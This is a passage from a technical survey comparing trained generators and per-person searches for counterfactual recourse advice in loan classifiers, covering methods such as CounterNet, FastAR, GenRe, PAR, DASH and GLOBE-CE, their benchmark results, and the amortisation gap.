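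The measured speeds differ even more. On Adult, the generator took 1.7 milliseconds per person in the tests by Guo and colleagues and 120 milliseconds in those by Verma and colleagues. Only comparisons within a single experiment are therefore a good guide to which method is faster.

### Training the classifier and generator together (2021)

Mahajan and colleagues started with a trained classifier. CounterNet (Guo and colleagues, first released in 2021 and published in revised form in 2023) trains the classifier and the generator together. An encoder turns the applicant's features into a short code, and a predictor uses the code to make the decision. The generator receives the code and the predictor's last internal values, which contain information about where the decision boundary lies. During training, the counterfactual goes back through the encoder and predictor to check that the decision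 changes.

CounterNet has three losses. Let y be the true outcome in the data (1 for favourable, 0 for unfavourable), p the predicted probability of a favourable outcome for the original person, and p' the same probability for the counterfactual. For each person, the losses are

L₁ = (y − p)²

L₂ = (p − (1 − p'))²

L₃ = (x − x')².

L₁ rewards accurate predictions, L₂ rewards opposite decisions, and L₃ rewards small changes. For example, if the original person has p = 0.2, L₂ is zero when the counterfactual has p' = 0.8.

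L₁ and L₂ pull the classifier in opposite directions if it is trained in the obvious way, by minimising a weighted sum of all three losses. Suppose the true outcome is 0 and the classifier correctly predicts p = 0.2. L₁ is then p², which falls as p moves towards 0. If the counterfactual is very close to the original, p' is nearly equal to p, so L₂ is roughly (2p − 1)², which falls as p moves towards 0.5. The slopes at p = 0.2 are 0.4 for L₁ and −2.4 for L₂. The easiest way to give two near-identical people opposite decisions is to make the classifier unsure about both. Guo and colleagues prove that the two gradients conflict in this way whenever the classifier is on the right side of 0.5 and the counterfactual is close to the original. They also show that letting L₂ change the classifier makes its output steeper, so tiny changes in a person's features can flip the decision.

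They solve this by updating the weights twice for each batch. The first update uses only L₁ and trains the classifier to be accurate. The second uses L₂ and L₃ and changes only the generator. When Guo and colleagues combined L₁, L₂ and L₃ in a single update, validity on Adult fell from 100% to 64% and the average distance rose by about a quarter. With two updates, the classifier's accuracy on Adult was 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for a classifier trained alone.

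CounterNet took 0.64 milliseconds per person on the Adult dataset, whereas the method of Wachter and colleagues took 1,432, over two thousand times as long. At those speeds, a hundred thousand applicants would take about a minute with CounterNet and about forty hours with Wachter's method. It is less clear which method requires people to change less, because the results differ between versions of the CounterNet paper. In the January 2022 preprint, Guo and colleagues reported validity of 99.5% for CounterNet and 75.8% for Wachter's method, with total distances of 7.17 and 5.84. On those figures, CounterNet worked for many more people but required 23% more change. The published version reports validity of 100% and 76%, and distances per input of 0.196 and 0.202, so CounterNet still worked for many more people and required slightly less change.

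The result for Wachter's method did not change, since Adult has 29 inputs after encoding and 5.84 divided by 29 is 0.202. CounterNet's distance fell from 0.247 to 0.196. This may be because the second update changed all the weights, including the classifier's, in the preprint but not in the published version. Neither comparison is entirely fair to CounterNet, because Guo and colleagues' distance measure includes invalid recommendations, so a method that stops short of the boundary for a quarter of people scores better for those shorter moves.

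Guo and colleagues also trained the classifier first and the generator afterwards. Validity stayed at 99% or 100% on all four datasets, but distances were 18% to 47% shorter with joint training. They attribute this to a closer fit between the classifier and the generator. That doesn't quite explain the result, because in the published version the generator's losses never change the classifier, so it should end up much as it would if trained alone. Perhaps a generator learns a boundary more easily as the boundary forms than after it is finished.

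Joint training requires control of the classifier, so it suits a lender building a new system but not one that bought its scoring model from someone else. For an existing model, Guo and colleagues suggest training CounterNet's predictor to imitate it. The advice would then be valid for the imitation, but some of it would fail where the two models disagree.

CounterNet can also handle features that nobody can change. Masking changes to these features only in the finished advice can make it invalid, so Guo and colleagues also apply the mask during training, before calculating the losses. The generator then learns to compensate by changing other features. On three datasets, this left validity unchanged and altered the distance per input by less than 0.01. They tested features that are fixed for everyone, such as gender, but not constraints that vary from person to person.

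A short distance does not always mean reasonable advice. In an example from the preprint, CounterNet's recommendation to someone who left education after high school and works 48 hours a week is to get a doctorate and work 33.5 hours. Every change of education category adds the same amount to the distance, so a doctorate adds no more than a year of college.

Some of the same researchers later extended the approach in *Distributionally Robust counterfactual Explanations via an End-to-End Training Approach* (Guo, Jia and colleagues), training for recourse that remains valid after the lender updates its model.

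### Learning a sequence of steps (2022)

FastAR, which Verma and colleagues published in 2022, recommends a series of steps instead of a single finished counterfactual. It treats recourse as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model for problems where each choice leads to a new situation and a new choice. A *state* is a person's current feature values, and an *action* changes one of them. The *transition function* determines which state follows, and the *reward* is a number that measures how good the result is. FastAR learns a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in every state.

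Verma and colleagues explain this with a small grid. Two features, a and b, can each be 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine states. An action raises or lowers one feature by 1 and costs 1. The classifier accepts only the state (2, 2), and the next action from there ends the process with a reward of 10. Someone at (0, 0) needs four actions to reach (2, 2) and one more to finish, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. The best possible total from each state, leaving aside a small discount for later rewards, is:

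| | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| b = 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| b = 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The best policy always moves to a neighbouring state with a higher value. Once a model has learned this policy, it can guide a person from any starting point without a new search.

Constraints also fit naturally in the transition function. In a second example, the features are age group, education and race. No action changes race or lowers age or education, and raising education by one level has a 50% chance of moving the person into the next age group. The policy can only choose among possible actions, so its advice follows these rules automatically, whereas a penalty in a loss function only discourages breaking them.

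Real features have too many combinations to list in a table, so FastAR uses a neural network as its policy and trains it by *reinforcement learning*. The network tries actions on people from the training data, and training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher total reward than expected. The reward subtracts the cost of each action and a penalty for moving away from real examples in the data. It adds 100 points when the classifier accepts the person. Until then, it adds the classifier's probability of acceptance, so the network can learn before its first success. Training uses the classifier only through its outputs, so FastAR also works with decision trees and with models that the developer cannot inspect.

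Verma and colleagues tested FastAR on a neural network trained on each of three datasets. Its validity was 97.3% on German Credit, 100% on Adult and 99.9% on Credit Default, and it took between 0.015 and 0.07 seconds per person. The table gives their results for German Credit. "Greedy" chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, and the three versions of DiCE use random search, gradient search and the generator of Mahajan and colleagues.

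| Method | Validity (%) | Distance, numerical features | Features changed | Constraints respected (%) | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAR | 97.3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 100 | 0.07 |
| Greedy | 49.8 | 0.07 | 1.8 | 100 | 4.59 |
| DiCE-Random | 100 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 93.4 | 0.17 |
| DiCE-Gradient | 100 | 0.27 | 6.3 | 82.9 | 7.10 |
| DiCE-VAE | 77.8 | 0.80 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| MACE, logistic regression | 100 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 97.1 | 38.45 |
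| MACE, random forest | 100 | 0.22 | 2.6 | 74.2 | 101.29 |

This table cannot show that FastAR finds shorter moves than MACE, an exact method, because the two ran on different classifiers. MACE was too slow on the neural network, so Verma and colleagues ran it on logistic regression and a random forest. These classifiers also refused different groups of people (210 and 287, against 257 for the neural network). The table also uses a different distance from the one MACE minimises. MACE changed categorical features less than FastAR did and numerical features more. The table is good evidence that FastAR is fast and usually valid, but it provides very little evidence of how close FastAR's advice comes to the smallest change that would work.

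The speed comparison also needs care. The neural network had only eight hidden units, so there were at most 256 combinations of units switched on and off. A mixed-integer solver like that of Mohammadi and colleagues might have handled it quickly, even though MACE could not. DiCE-Random took only 0.17 seconds, fast enough for someone waiting at a screen, but its advice was worse. On Adult, its average distance for numerical features was 0.82, against 0.04 for FastAR.

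Comparing FastAR with the greedy method gives some idea of what training contributed. On Adult, the greedy method reached 97.7% validity with the same numerical distance as FastAR, so a single well-chosen change must be enough for most people in that dataset. Its validity was only 50% on German Credit and 65% on Credit Default. Greedy search can miss a route whose first step looks unpromising, while a policy trained on total reward can learn to take that step for its later benefit.

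FastAR satisfied every constraint because of its design and the information it received. Verma and colleagues gave it the full set of rules, such as the rule that a person who gains education must also get older. MACE and most versions of DiCE received only a list of fixed features, and DiCE-VAE received neither the rules nor the list.

### Learning from people the lender accepted (2025)

Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025), in *From Search to Sampling*, address the missing answers more directly with GenRe, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They create training pairs from data that the lender already has. Each refused person gets a partner from among real people who had a favourable outcome and whom the classifier also accepts with enough confidence. The probability of choosing a particular partner x⁺ is proportional to

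e^(−λ C(x, x⁺)),

where C is the cost of moving from x to x⁺. A large λ makes GenRe favour close partners. In the experiments λ was 5, so if a refused person had two possible partners, at distances of 0.2 and 0.6, GenRe would choose the closer one about 88% of the time. If two people differ in a feature that nobody can change, the cost is infinite and GenRe never pairs them.

GenRe then trains a transformer to predict each refused person's accepted partner. The transformer generates the counterfactual one feature at a time, with each value depending on the earlier ones. For a new applicant, GenRe draws ten counterfactuals and returns the one with the highest classifier confidence. The output tends to be plausible because the training partners are real people. Training doesn't require gradients through the classifier because every pair already contains a refused person and an accepted one.

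Garg and colleagues prove that this pairing is *consistent*, meaning that averages over the training pairs approach averages over the target distribution as the number of accepted people in the data, N, grows. The target distribution gives more weight to a counterfactual if it is close to the applicant and common among people with favourable outcomes, and no weight if it is invalid. According to their analysis, the error in the average counterfactual shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

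The convergence result requires the classifier to agree with the true probabilities about who is more likely than not to have a favourable outcome, and the 1/N rate requires it to match those probabilities exactly. Real classifiers meet neither condition. The proof also covers only the training pairs, which a network can still learn badly, particularly for applicants unlike most people in the data. The training target is a distribution over many plausible counterfactuals, rather than the one that takes the least effort to reach.

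Garg and colleagues scored each method by adding its validity to the share of its counterfactuals that an outlier detector classified as normal, then subtracting the cost divided by the number of features. The highest possible score is 2. GenRe scored 1.93 on Adult, 1.89 on COMPAS and 1.90 on HELOC, a dataset of home-credit applicants. CRUDS, the best of the eight other methods in the main comparison, scored 1.72, 1.83 and 1.37.

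This score gives cost very little weight. GenRe's average cost on Adult was 0.69, more than twice the 0.31 for Wachter's method, but the score divides cost by the 13 features, which reduces the difference to 0.03 points. The test of validity was also unusual, because Garg and colleagues used a random forest as the real decision-maker and hid it from every method. Wachter's method therefore had to search against a neural network trained on the same data. Only 51% of its recommendations on Adult then passed the random forest, compared with essentially all of GenRe's. This is a serious concern for anyone who gives advice about a classifier they cannot see, but less so for a lender that can search against its own classifier.

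A simple lookup, which gave each person the nearest partner from the group used for training, also did surprisingly well in tests by Garg and colleagues. It scored 1.90 on COMPAS, slightly above GenRe, and 1.88 on HELOC, slightly below, and its average cost was lower on all three datasets. GenRe had a clear advantage only on Adult, where the lookup's validity was 85%. For a lender with records of many accepted customers, a fast lookup may be nearly as good as a trained generator and much easier to maintain.

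Other recent work adds requirements to the training. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes CARMA as using a learned causal model to predict which features to change and by how much. The PAR generator of Sabu and colleagues learns to favour feature values that are common among accepted people and rare among refused ones.

### One step for a whole time series (2026)

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to time series, such as heartbeat traces and sensor readings. A series may contain hundreds of points, and changing them separately tends to produce jagged, unrealistic shapes. Li and colleagues first train an autoencoder that compresses each series into a code of 8 to 64 numbers. A policy network, the *actor*, changes this code in a single step, and the decoder turns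 the result back into a full series.

The reward is 1 if the classifier gives the new series the desired label and 0 otherwise. This jump provides no useful gradient for training, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the reward. The critic's predictions vary smoothly, so their gradient can be used to train the actor. A penalty for distance keeps the new series close to the original. Like FastAR, the method needs only the classifier's outputs, but its actor makes one decision instead of a sequence.

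On 13 public datasets, the trained policy's average validity was 95%, and most results were between 80% and 100%. Two of the per-instance methods, TimeX and Info-CELS, often came close to 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets. Another, Glacier, failed completely on some. The best searches could therefore achieve higher validity than the trained policy, but the policy was much less likely to produce a very bad result. A company that had to run one method on everything would probably prefer the policy for that reason.

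The policy takes milliseconds per series. Including training, its total time was the lowest on the largest datasets but not on the smallest, which had as few as 28 series to explain.

The policy's counterfactuals were farther from the original series than those of TimeX, Info-CELS and Wachter's method, both in total change and in straight-line distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which spreads any change in the code over the whole series, whereas a direct search can alter only a few points. The largest change at any single point was similar to that of TimeX and Info-CELS, and outlier detectors generally rated the policy's series as more realistic. The extra distance makes it harder to see which part of a heartbeat trace affected the classifier's decision, and in a loan decision it would mean more for the applicant to change.

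## The case for a short search per person

An applicant waiting at a screen will not notice whether advice takes a millisecond or half a second to produce. A trained model takes a millisecond, and supporters of a short search think the lender should use the rest of the half second to test hundreds of variations on the model's answer. Such a search cannot prove that no easier change would work, but it may correct most of the model's mistakes, or even replace the model. It can start from the model's prediction, the applicant's current features, or a direction of change that the lender has worked out for a whole group.

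### Predicting a recommendation, then repairing it

PAR, the method of Sabu and colleagues, starts from a prediction. It divides each numerical feature into bins, such as savings of £1,000 to £5,000, and recommends a bin for each feature instead of an exact amount. It then fits two probabilistic circuits, density models of the same sum-and-product type that LiCE uses. One estimates the probability of a set of feature values among accepted people (p⁺), and the other estimates it among refused people (p⁻).

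The circuits suit training because they can take probabilities as inputs. For each feature, PAR's generator assigns a probability to every bin, and the circuit's output is linear in those probabilities. Suppose p⁺ is 0.02 if the applicant's savings are in the lowest bin and 0.08 if they are in the next bin up. If the generator gives these bins probabilities of 70% and 30%, the circuit returns 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.038. Moving one percentage point of probability from the lower bin to the higher one adds 0.0006 to the output. Training can use these gradients exactly, whereas LiCE has to approximate its density model to fit it into a solver.

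The generator's inputs are the features that nobody can change, the applicant's own log-probability under p⁺, and a summary from a *neighbourhood encoder*, so it does not receive the applicant's income or savings directly. PAR draws a pool of examples from p⁺, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and finds the ones that differ from the applicant in the fewest features. The encoder processes each of these neighbours' distance from the applicant and log-probability, then averages the results across neighbours. The summary lets two people of the same sex and race receive different advice. On German Credit, removing the encoder changed over 94% of the generator's raw outputs by more than 0.5, so the generator clearly relies on the summary, although this does not show that the summary improves the advice.

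The training loss combines several aims:

- A validity term penalises the generator when the classifier would refuse its output.
- A proximity term penalises it for changing too many features. If the chances of changing three features are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the expected number of changes is 2.3, and with a budget of 2 the penalty is (2.3 − 2)² = 0.09.
- Two plausibility terms reward a high p⁺ and a low p⁻.
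- A sparsity term rewards keeping each feature in its current bin.
- An entropy term rewards committing to one bin instead of spreading probability over several.

Resembling accepted people is not always enough to be accepted by the classifier. When Sabu and colleagues dropped the validity term, validity before any repair fell from 97% to 87% on Adult, from 93% to 5% on German Credit, and from 98% to 18% on Give Me Some Credit.

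PAR enforces actionability by masking forbidden bins before the generator selects one. If age cannot fall, every lower age bin gets a probability of zero. If education can rise only when age rises too, PAR excludes combinations in which education rises but age does not. Every recommendation in the tests therefore stayed within the limits on change, including those that the classifier rejected.

The repair begins once the generator has chosen its most probable bin for each feature. If the classifier accepts the result, PAR restores changed features to their original values one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the advice valid. In the earlier loan example, the score is 2 × income + savings − 10. Suppose the generator moves the applicant from (3, 2) to (4, 3), which scores 1 and is valid. Restoring savings gives (4, 2), which scores 0 and is still valid, so the applicant only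 has to raise income by 1.

If the classifier rejects the generator's choice, PAR tries every other bin for every feature that can change, again one feature at a time. It considers only candidates that change no more features than the generator did. Of those the classifier accepts, PAR takes the highest-scoring one and restores features as before. If the classifier accepts none, PAR returns the candidate that came closest to approval, which the lender would still refuse.

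These rules keep the search short but limit what it can fix. Suppose the generator recommends (3, 3), which scores −1, and savings cannot rise further. An income of 4 with savings left at 2 would work, but reaching it requires both restoring savings and raising income, and PAR tries only single changes. The search also restores a feature completely or not at all. If the generator recommends (5, 2), restoring income would make the advice invalid, so the applicant has to raise income by 2 when 1 would be enough. Because repair prioritises the classifier's score over closeness, it may replace a refused recommendation with one that goes well past the boundary.

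This kind of search could also help with personal constraints, which trained models handle poorly. Masking left the applicant with a fixed salary at (3, 2.4), short of approval. A local search could try other values for savings and find that 4 is enough. PAR's search already begins by restoring fixed features, so a lender could in principle add the applicant's salary to the list of those features. Sabu and colleagues do not suggest this, and say that changing the list requires retraining the generator.

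### What the repair gains

The table gives Sabu and colleagues' results for PAR and the version of LiCE that requires median plausibility. Distance is the sum of the feature changes, each divided by a measure of how much that feature varies. Times are medians.

| Dataset | Method | Validity (%) | Distance | Features changed | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | PAR, no repair | 93.6 | 9.23 | 4.75 | 0.195 |
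| | PAR with repair | 98.5 | 6.43 | 3.26 | 1.134 |
| | LiCE | 92.0 | 1.68 | 2.90 | 17.7 |
| German Credit | PAR, no repair | 95.4 | 10.49 | 6.92 | 0.092 |
| | PAR with repair | 100 | 6.00 | 3.59 | 1.018 |
| | LiCE | 99.1 | 0.47 | 1.22 | 2.93 |
| Give Me Some Credit | PAR, no repair | 85.7 | 11.86 | 4.65 | 0.209 |
| | PAR with repair | 99.2 | 6.28 | 2.22 | 1.261 |
| | LiCE | 6.1 | 15.21 | 5.20 | 122.5 |

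The comparison of PAR with and without repair is sound because both versions use the same classifier and features. Repair took about one extra second per person. It removed at least three-quarters of the invalid recommendations on each dataset and shortened the average distance by 30% to 47%. It made the advice more plausible on Adult and Give Me Some Credit but slightly less plausible on German Credit. The drop in distance shows how much unnecessary change the generator had recommended. On Give Me Some Credit, the average number of changed features fell by more than half.

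The comparison with LiCE is much weaker. PAR and LiCE use different classifiers and density models, and PAR works on binned features while LiCE works on the original ones. Sabu and colleagues took LiCE's times from the paper by Němeček and colleagues rather than remeasuring them. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they set PAR's approval threshold at a predicted probability of only 0.06 because the scores clustered near zero.

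LiCE's own paper reports very different figures for the same version of the method, with validity of 60% rather than 6% on Give Me Some Credit and an average distance of 9.7 rather than 1.68 on Adult. Part of the difference may come from the choice of people, since Němeček and colleagues included both accepted and refused people, while Sabu and colleagues used only refused people. The table is therefore weak evidence that PAR's advice on Adult takes nearly four times as much effort as LiCE's, or that LiCE hardly ever works on Give Me Some Credit.

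LiCE spends much of its time on plausibility. When Němeček and colleagues ran the same solver without the density model, its median times were 0.8 to 1.6 seconds on the three datasets, and it still found valid, actionable advice for nearly everyone. PAR with repair took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds. The machines may have differed, but for small networks like these, exact search for the nearest counterfactual seems to take about as long as prediction followed by repair. PAR's speed advantage appears when the lender also wants the advice to lead to a profile like those of real accepted people.

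### A faster search with no trained generator

A search that starts from the applicant can also be fast enough that no generator is needed. DASH, which Pal and colleagues designed for deep networks, needs only the classifier and its weights. It first measures the applicant's shortfall, which is how much the score has to rise.

DASH first tries changing one feature at a time. The network's weights give an upper limit on how fast the score can change with each feature, and therefore a minimum for the change required. In the loan example, each unit of income adds 2 points and each unit of savings adds 1, so an applicant who is 2 points short must raise income by at least 1 or savings by at least 2. These amounts are enough here because the score is linear. In a deep network the true slope may be much lower than the limit, so DASH tries several multiples of the minimum. It also tries both ends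 of each feature's permitted range and every permitted category.

DASH then changes several features together. A ReLU network is linear around any point until one of its units switches on or off, so DASH can calculate the local slope and estimate where the decision boundary would be if that slope continued. The best direction depends on how the size of a change is measured. For the applicant at (3, 2), the shortest straight-line move is 0.89 in the direction (2, 1), while the smallest total change raises income alone by 1. If size means the largest change in any one feature, the best move raises both income and savings by 2/3. In a deep network, a unit may switch along the way and leave the candidate short of the boundary, in which case DASH calculates a new slope at that point.

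Continuing from one candidate to the next can produce an indirect route, so DASH also uses each new slope to draw a straight line from the applicant's original features. The information about the boundary gathered along the indirect route may then lead to a shorter, direct move.

Each round of the search produces many candidates, which the classifier evaluates in batches. DASH keeps a *beam* of up to 16 refused candidates for the next round. It ranks them by their distance from the applicant plus an estimate of the distance remaining. Suppose one candidate is 0.4 from the applicant and has removed half the shortfall. At that rate it needs another 0.4, for a total of 0.8. A second candidate is only 0.3 away but has removed a quarter of the shortfall, so its estimated total is 1.2 and it ranks lower. DASH also requires the candidates in the beam to be some distance apart, so that it does not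 spend the round on near-copies. It drops any candidate that is farther from the applicant than the best valid answer.

After at most ten rounds, DASH uses bisection to try to shrink the numerical changes in its best answer while keeping the answer valid. In the loan example, this could cut an unnecessary income rise of 2 down to 1, whereas PAR's search would leave it at 2. Every candidate stays within the limits on what the applicant can change, so DASH does not waste time on advice the lender would have to discard.

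Pal and colleagues tested DASH on 9,000 cases, covering networks of 2 to 32 layers, four datasets and three measures of cost. DASH took a median of 0.061 seconds per case on an ordinary processor, and in 94.6% of cases it found a valid answer within 5% of the shortest found by any of the ten heuristics. The next best overall, PGD-bisect, combines gradient steps with bisection. It met the same standard in 41.1% of cases and took a median of 0.298 seconds.

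Those figures only compare heuristics with one another, and all the heuristics may have missed a much shorter move. Better evidence comes from the 3,448 cases in which an exact solver proved what the lowest possible cost was. DASH returned a valid answer in every one, with 82.7% of its answers within 1% of that minimum and about 95% within 5%. These are probably the easier cases, since they leave out the deepest networks and every case in which the solver ran out of time. It is therefore hard to say how close DASH comes to the optimum on the deepest networks, where lenders would most need a heuristic.

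In the main tests by Pal and colleagues, DASH did best in 36 of the 60 combinations of dataset, network depth and cost measure and tied in three. Another heuristic did better in the remaining 21. Most of these losses were on HELOC, where PGD-bisect did better on two of the cost measures and FAB, a method for finding small changes that fool a classifier, did better on the third for networks with at least four layers. Others were on Give Me Some Credit, mainly when cost was the largest change in any one feature.

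The results were also mixed on PBMC3k, a dataset of gene activity in individual blood cells, which required a much wider network. Under two of the cost measures, PGD-bisect came within 5% of the best known answer in every case, while DASH did so in 69% to 87% of cases. Under total change, DASH did so in about 71% of cases and the next best method in only 29%. Pal and colleagues conclude that DASH is most useful for data that combine numerical and categorical features, as loan applications usually do.

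DASH was not compared with a trained generator, so a lender cannot use these results to choose between the two. DASH also minimises only distance and aims only just past the boundary, so it does not favour plausible advice. It currently works only for ReLU networks whose weights are available, and it cannot handle causal links between features. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) also uses no trained generator, but it only needs to query the classifier, and it looks for several different valid options to offer the applicant.

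*RecourseBench* compared searches with generators, although it did not include DASH or PAR. For a neural network on its Credit dataset, a search called Diverse Dist., which starts from accepted people in the training data, took 0.71 seconds for a group of up to 50 people. All its recommendations were valid, and their average straight-line distance was 0.38. For the same group, the trained generator CFRL took 0.67 seconds, with 96% validity and an average distance of 1.32. Another, CFVAE, took 0.74 seconds, with 100% validity and an average distance of 2.00. For a group of this size, the search therefore gave much closer recommendations in about the same time.

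The group was so small that starting each program may account for much of the time, and the three methods' times might differ more on a larger group. Some searches were slow in the same test, with DiCE taking 349 seconds and a method called PROBE taking 764. So the choice of search algorithm can affect speed more than whether the lender has trained a generator.

### A shared direction with a personal distance

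A lender can shorten each search further by doing part of it once for a whole group. The simplest group advice is a fixed rule, such as "raise income by 1". If three refused applicants in the loan example are short by 2, 1 and 0.4 points, the rule gets all three accepted, but the third needs to raise income by only 0.2. A rise of 0.5 would reduce the waste, but the first applicant would still be refused.

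Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, fix the direction for the group and let the distance vary. An applicant's counterfactual is

x' = x + kδ,

where δ is the shared direction and k is that person's distance along it. If δ raises income by 1, the three applicants need k = 1, 0.5 and 0.2. All three are accepted, and nobody does more than that direction requires.

To choose δ, GLOBE-CE generates random directions of equal cost, applies each to everyone in the group, and keeps the one that changes the most decisions. It then tries up to 1,000 values of k and records the smallest that works for each person. This requires many runs of the classifier but no separate optimisation. Because k depends on the applicant's features, two people who receive the same direction can still be told to save very different amounts.

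Categorical features need separate handling because a person can't move part of the way from one category to another. GLOBE-CE represents a three-category feature as three numbers, 1 for the person's current category and 0 for the others. After adding kδ, it assigns the person to the category with the largest number. Suppose δ is (0.1, 0.3, 0.8). Someone in the first category then has 1 + 0.1k, 0.3k and 0.8k, and moves to the third once k exceeds 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. Someone in the second moves to the third once k exceeds 2. The shared direction therefore amounts to a list of rules, such as "if in category 1, change to category 3", and the list grows as k increases. On German Credit, changing the account-status feature to one particular category was enough to reverse the decision for 81% of refused applicants.

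Ley and colleagues tested GLOBE-CE with three types of classifier on each of four datasets. A single direction covered between 58% and 100% of the refused people, and the calculation took between 2 and 10 seconds for each population. With three directions, coverage was between 70% and 100%, and the longest calculation took 12.4 seconds. On HELOC with boosted decision trees, the two extra directions raised coverage from 58% to 80%. Ley and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to people having no recourse within the cost limit, which may be right, but trying random directions cannot prove that no such recourse exists.

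The shared direction can make the advice more demanding. *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) tested GLOBE-CE alongside the individual gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. On HELOC, both methods gave valid advice to everyone, but the average straight-line distance was 0.52 for GLOBE-CE and 0.16 for the individual search. On a dataset of law students the gap was smaller, 0.22 against 0.16. People in the same group may need quite different changes, and adjusting how far each person moves cannot correct a direction that doesn't suit them.

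In the same tests, GLOBE-CE's validity was at least 99% on five datasets and zero on the sixth, a set of handwritten digit images with 64 features. Furman and colleagues used gradient descent to find a single direction that worked for every image, so GLOBE-CE probably failed because random sampling rarely finds a good direction among so many features. Their method can also learn several directions and assign each person to one. Extra directions need not shorten the moves, because the objective has five terms besides distance, including plausibility and the number of groups. On HELOC, the average distance was 0.36 with one direction and 0.48 with 17 groups.

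GLOBE-CE is mainly meant to help auditors compare groups of people, and a direction is easy for them to read. Ley and colleagues showed explanations of two classifiers to people with a background in machine learning and asked whether recourse was harder for one group than another. Seven of the eight people who saw GLOBE-CE's explanations described the first classifier's bias correctly, compared with none of the eight who saw explanations from an older rule-based method. For the second classifier, the numbers were four and none. A lender advising individuals has less reason to use one direction for everyone. An applicant with a fixed salary, for example, can't follow a direction that raises income, whatever distance the lender chooses.

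*Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023) presents StEP, a method that chooses directions for each person and recalculates them as the person makes progress. StEP divides the training data into clusters. For each cluster, it adds up the vectors from the applicant to the cluster's accepted members, and it can give nearer members more weight. The applicant picks one of the resulting directions, makes some changes and, if refused again, returns for new directions. Someone who saved half of what they intended, or paid off a different debt, gets new advice based on their current finances. Each calculation is simple, but the applicant does not know at the start how much they will have to change to be approved.

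### Checking each prediction and passing on the failures

A lender that prefers to generate recommendations with a trained model can reserve the slower methods for the people who need them. Under a *check-and-route* rule, the lender runs the classifier on every recommendation and sends applicants only those it accepts. The remaining cases go to an exact solver, which either finds a valid recommendation or proves that none exists. If 95% of the model's recommendations are valid, the solver handles only 5 people in every 100.

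The check has to use the classifier that will make the decision and the values that the applicant will submit. PAR recommends bins, so if the lender's classifier uses exact amounts, the lender must pick an amount from each bin and test that. The lender should also check that the recommendation respects the limits on what the applicant can change. Otherwise, the applicant could be told to make changes that the classifier would accept but that they cannot make.

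The cases that reach the solver may be harder than average. A generator is more likely to fail for people unlike those in its training data, or for people with very few ways to get approved. The solver may be slow for some of the same people, and may run out of time without finding an answer or proving that none exists. A short search after the generator would leave fewer cases for the solver. PAR's repair, for example, cut the share of invalid recommendations on Give Me Some Credit from 14.3% to 0.8%. LiCE with its plausibility requirement often timed out on that dataset, so it would be a poor choice for the remaining cases, but the same solver without the density model usually finished in under a second.

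Checking validity doesn't help people whose recommendations work but require a larger change than necessary. If the generator tells the applicant at (3, 2) to raise income to 5, the classifier accepts the recommendation and the lender sends it, although an income of 4 would have been enough. In the *RecourseBench* results for the Credit dataset with a neural network, every recommendation from CFVAE would have passed the check, yet their average distance was more than five times that of recommendations from the search that started from accepted people.

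To catch these cases, the lender has to compare the recommendation with something else. It could run a fast search such as DASH for everyone and send whichever valid answer requires less effort. It could also use a solver to check whether any valid counterfactual requires, for example, less than half the effort of the recommendation. This is easier than finding the optimum, and the result is either a much better recommendation or a proof that the applicant is doing no more than twice the minimum. If even this takes too long to do for everyone, the lender can solve a random sample of cases exactly. It could then estimate the average unnecessary effort in its model's recommendations, but applicants outside the sample would still receive whatever the model predicted.

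## How much validity and cost a trained model gives up

Researchers have published few measurements of the amortisation gap. One of the most direct is in *CARMA* (Majumdar and Valera, 2024), which compared a trained model with an exhaustive search on simulated loan applicants. The model's advice worked for more than 99.8% of them. It cost 7% more than the search's advice according to the paper's results table, but 37% more according to its text. To interpret either figure, readers need to know why trained models fall short and how good the search was.

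### Where the gap comes from

Part of any shortfall may come from restricting the form an answer can take, rather than from training. In their study of image models, Cremer and colleagues call this loss the *approximation gap* and separate it from the amortisation gap. PAR, for example, recommends a bin such as savings of £1,000 to £5,000. If an applicant needs exactly £1,200, even the right bin is too wide to tell them so, and a longer search over bins would not help.

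Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on three sets of images. In the simplest version of their model, amortisation accounted for 48% of the total loss on handwritten digits, 58% on pictures of clothing and 72% on small colour photographs. This share grew as the images became harder to model. These percentages don't carry over to loan applications, which have far fewer features, but they are a reason to distrust results from very simple datasets.

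One cause of the amortisation gap is that a network can be too small to represent the best rule. Two weights are enough in the basic loan example, with its score of 2 × income + savings − 10, but not if the lender also accepts anyone with savings of at least 3. The best advice for the applicant at (3, 2) is then to move to (3.8, 2.4), while the best advice for a close neighbour is to raise savings alone by 1. A small network that cannot switch sharply between these answers will recommend something in between. For the applicant at (3, 2), the halfway point is (3.4, 2.7), which is invalid because it scores −0.5 and has savings below 3, even though both original moves are valid.

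When Cremer and colleagues gave their models a larger prediction network, the amortisation gap shrank by 17% to 47%. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), however, argues that a very flexible network can fit its training cases too closely and do worse on new ones.

Training can also fail to find the best weights for a network of a given size. Amos notes that a model trained directly on the objective can get stuck in a local optimum, much as a gradient search for one person can. The alternative is to solve some cases exactly and train the model to imitate the answers. But the usual imitation loss measures only the distance from the right answer. If the right income is 4, recommendations of 3.9 and 4.1 have the same loss, although the lender would refuse an applicant who reached 3.9 and accept one who reached 4.1. Imitation also works badly when several answers are equally good, because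 the model has no single target.

Even perfect training minimises only the average loss. Suppose 1% of applicants need unusual advice, and the model's recommendations for them cost 10 units more than necessary. This adds 0.1 to the average loss, the same as if everyone's recommendations cost 0.1 units more, though a lender might consider the two outcomes very different.

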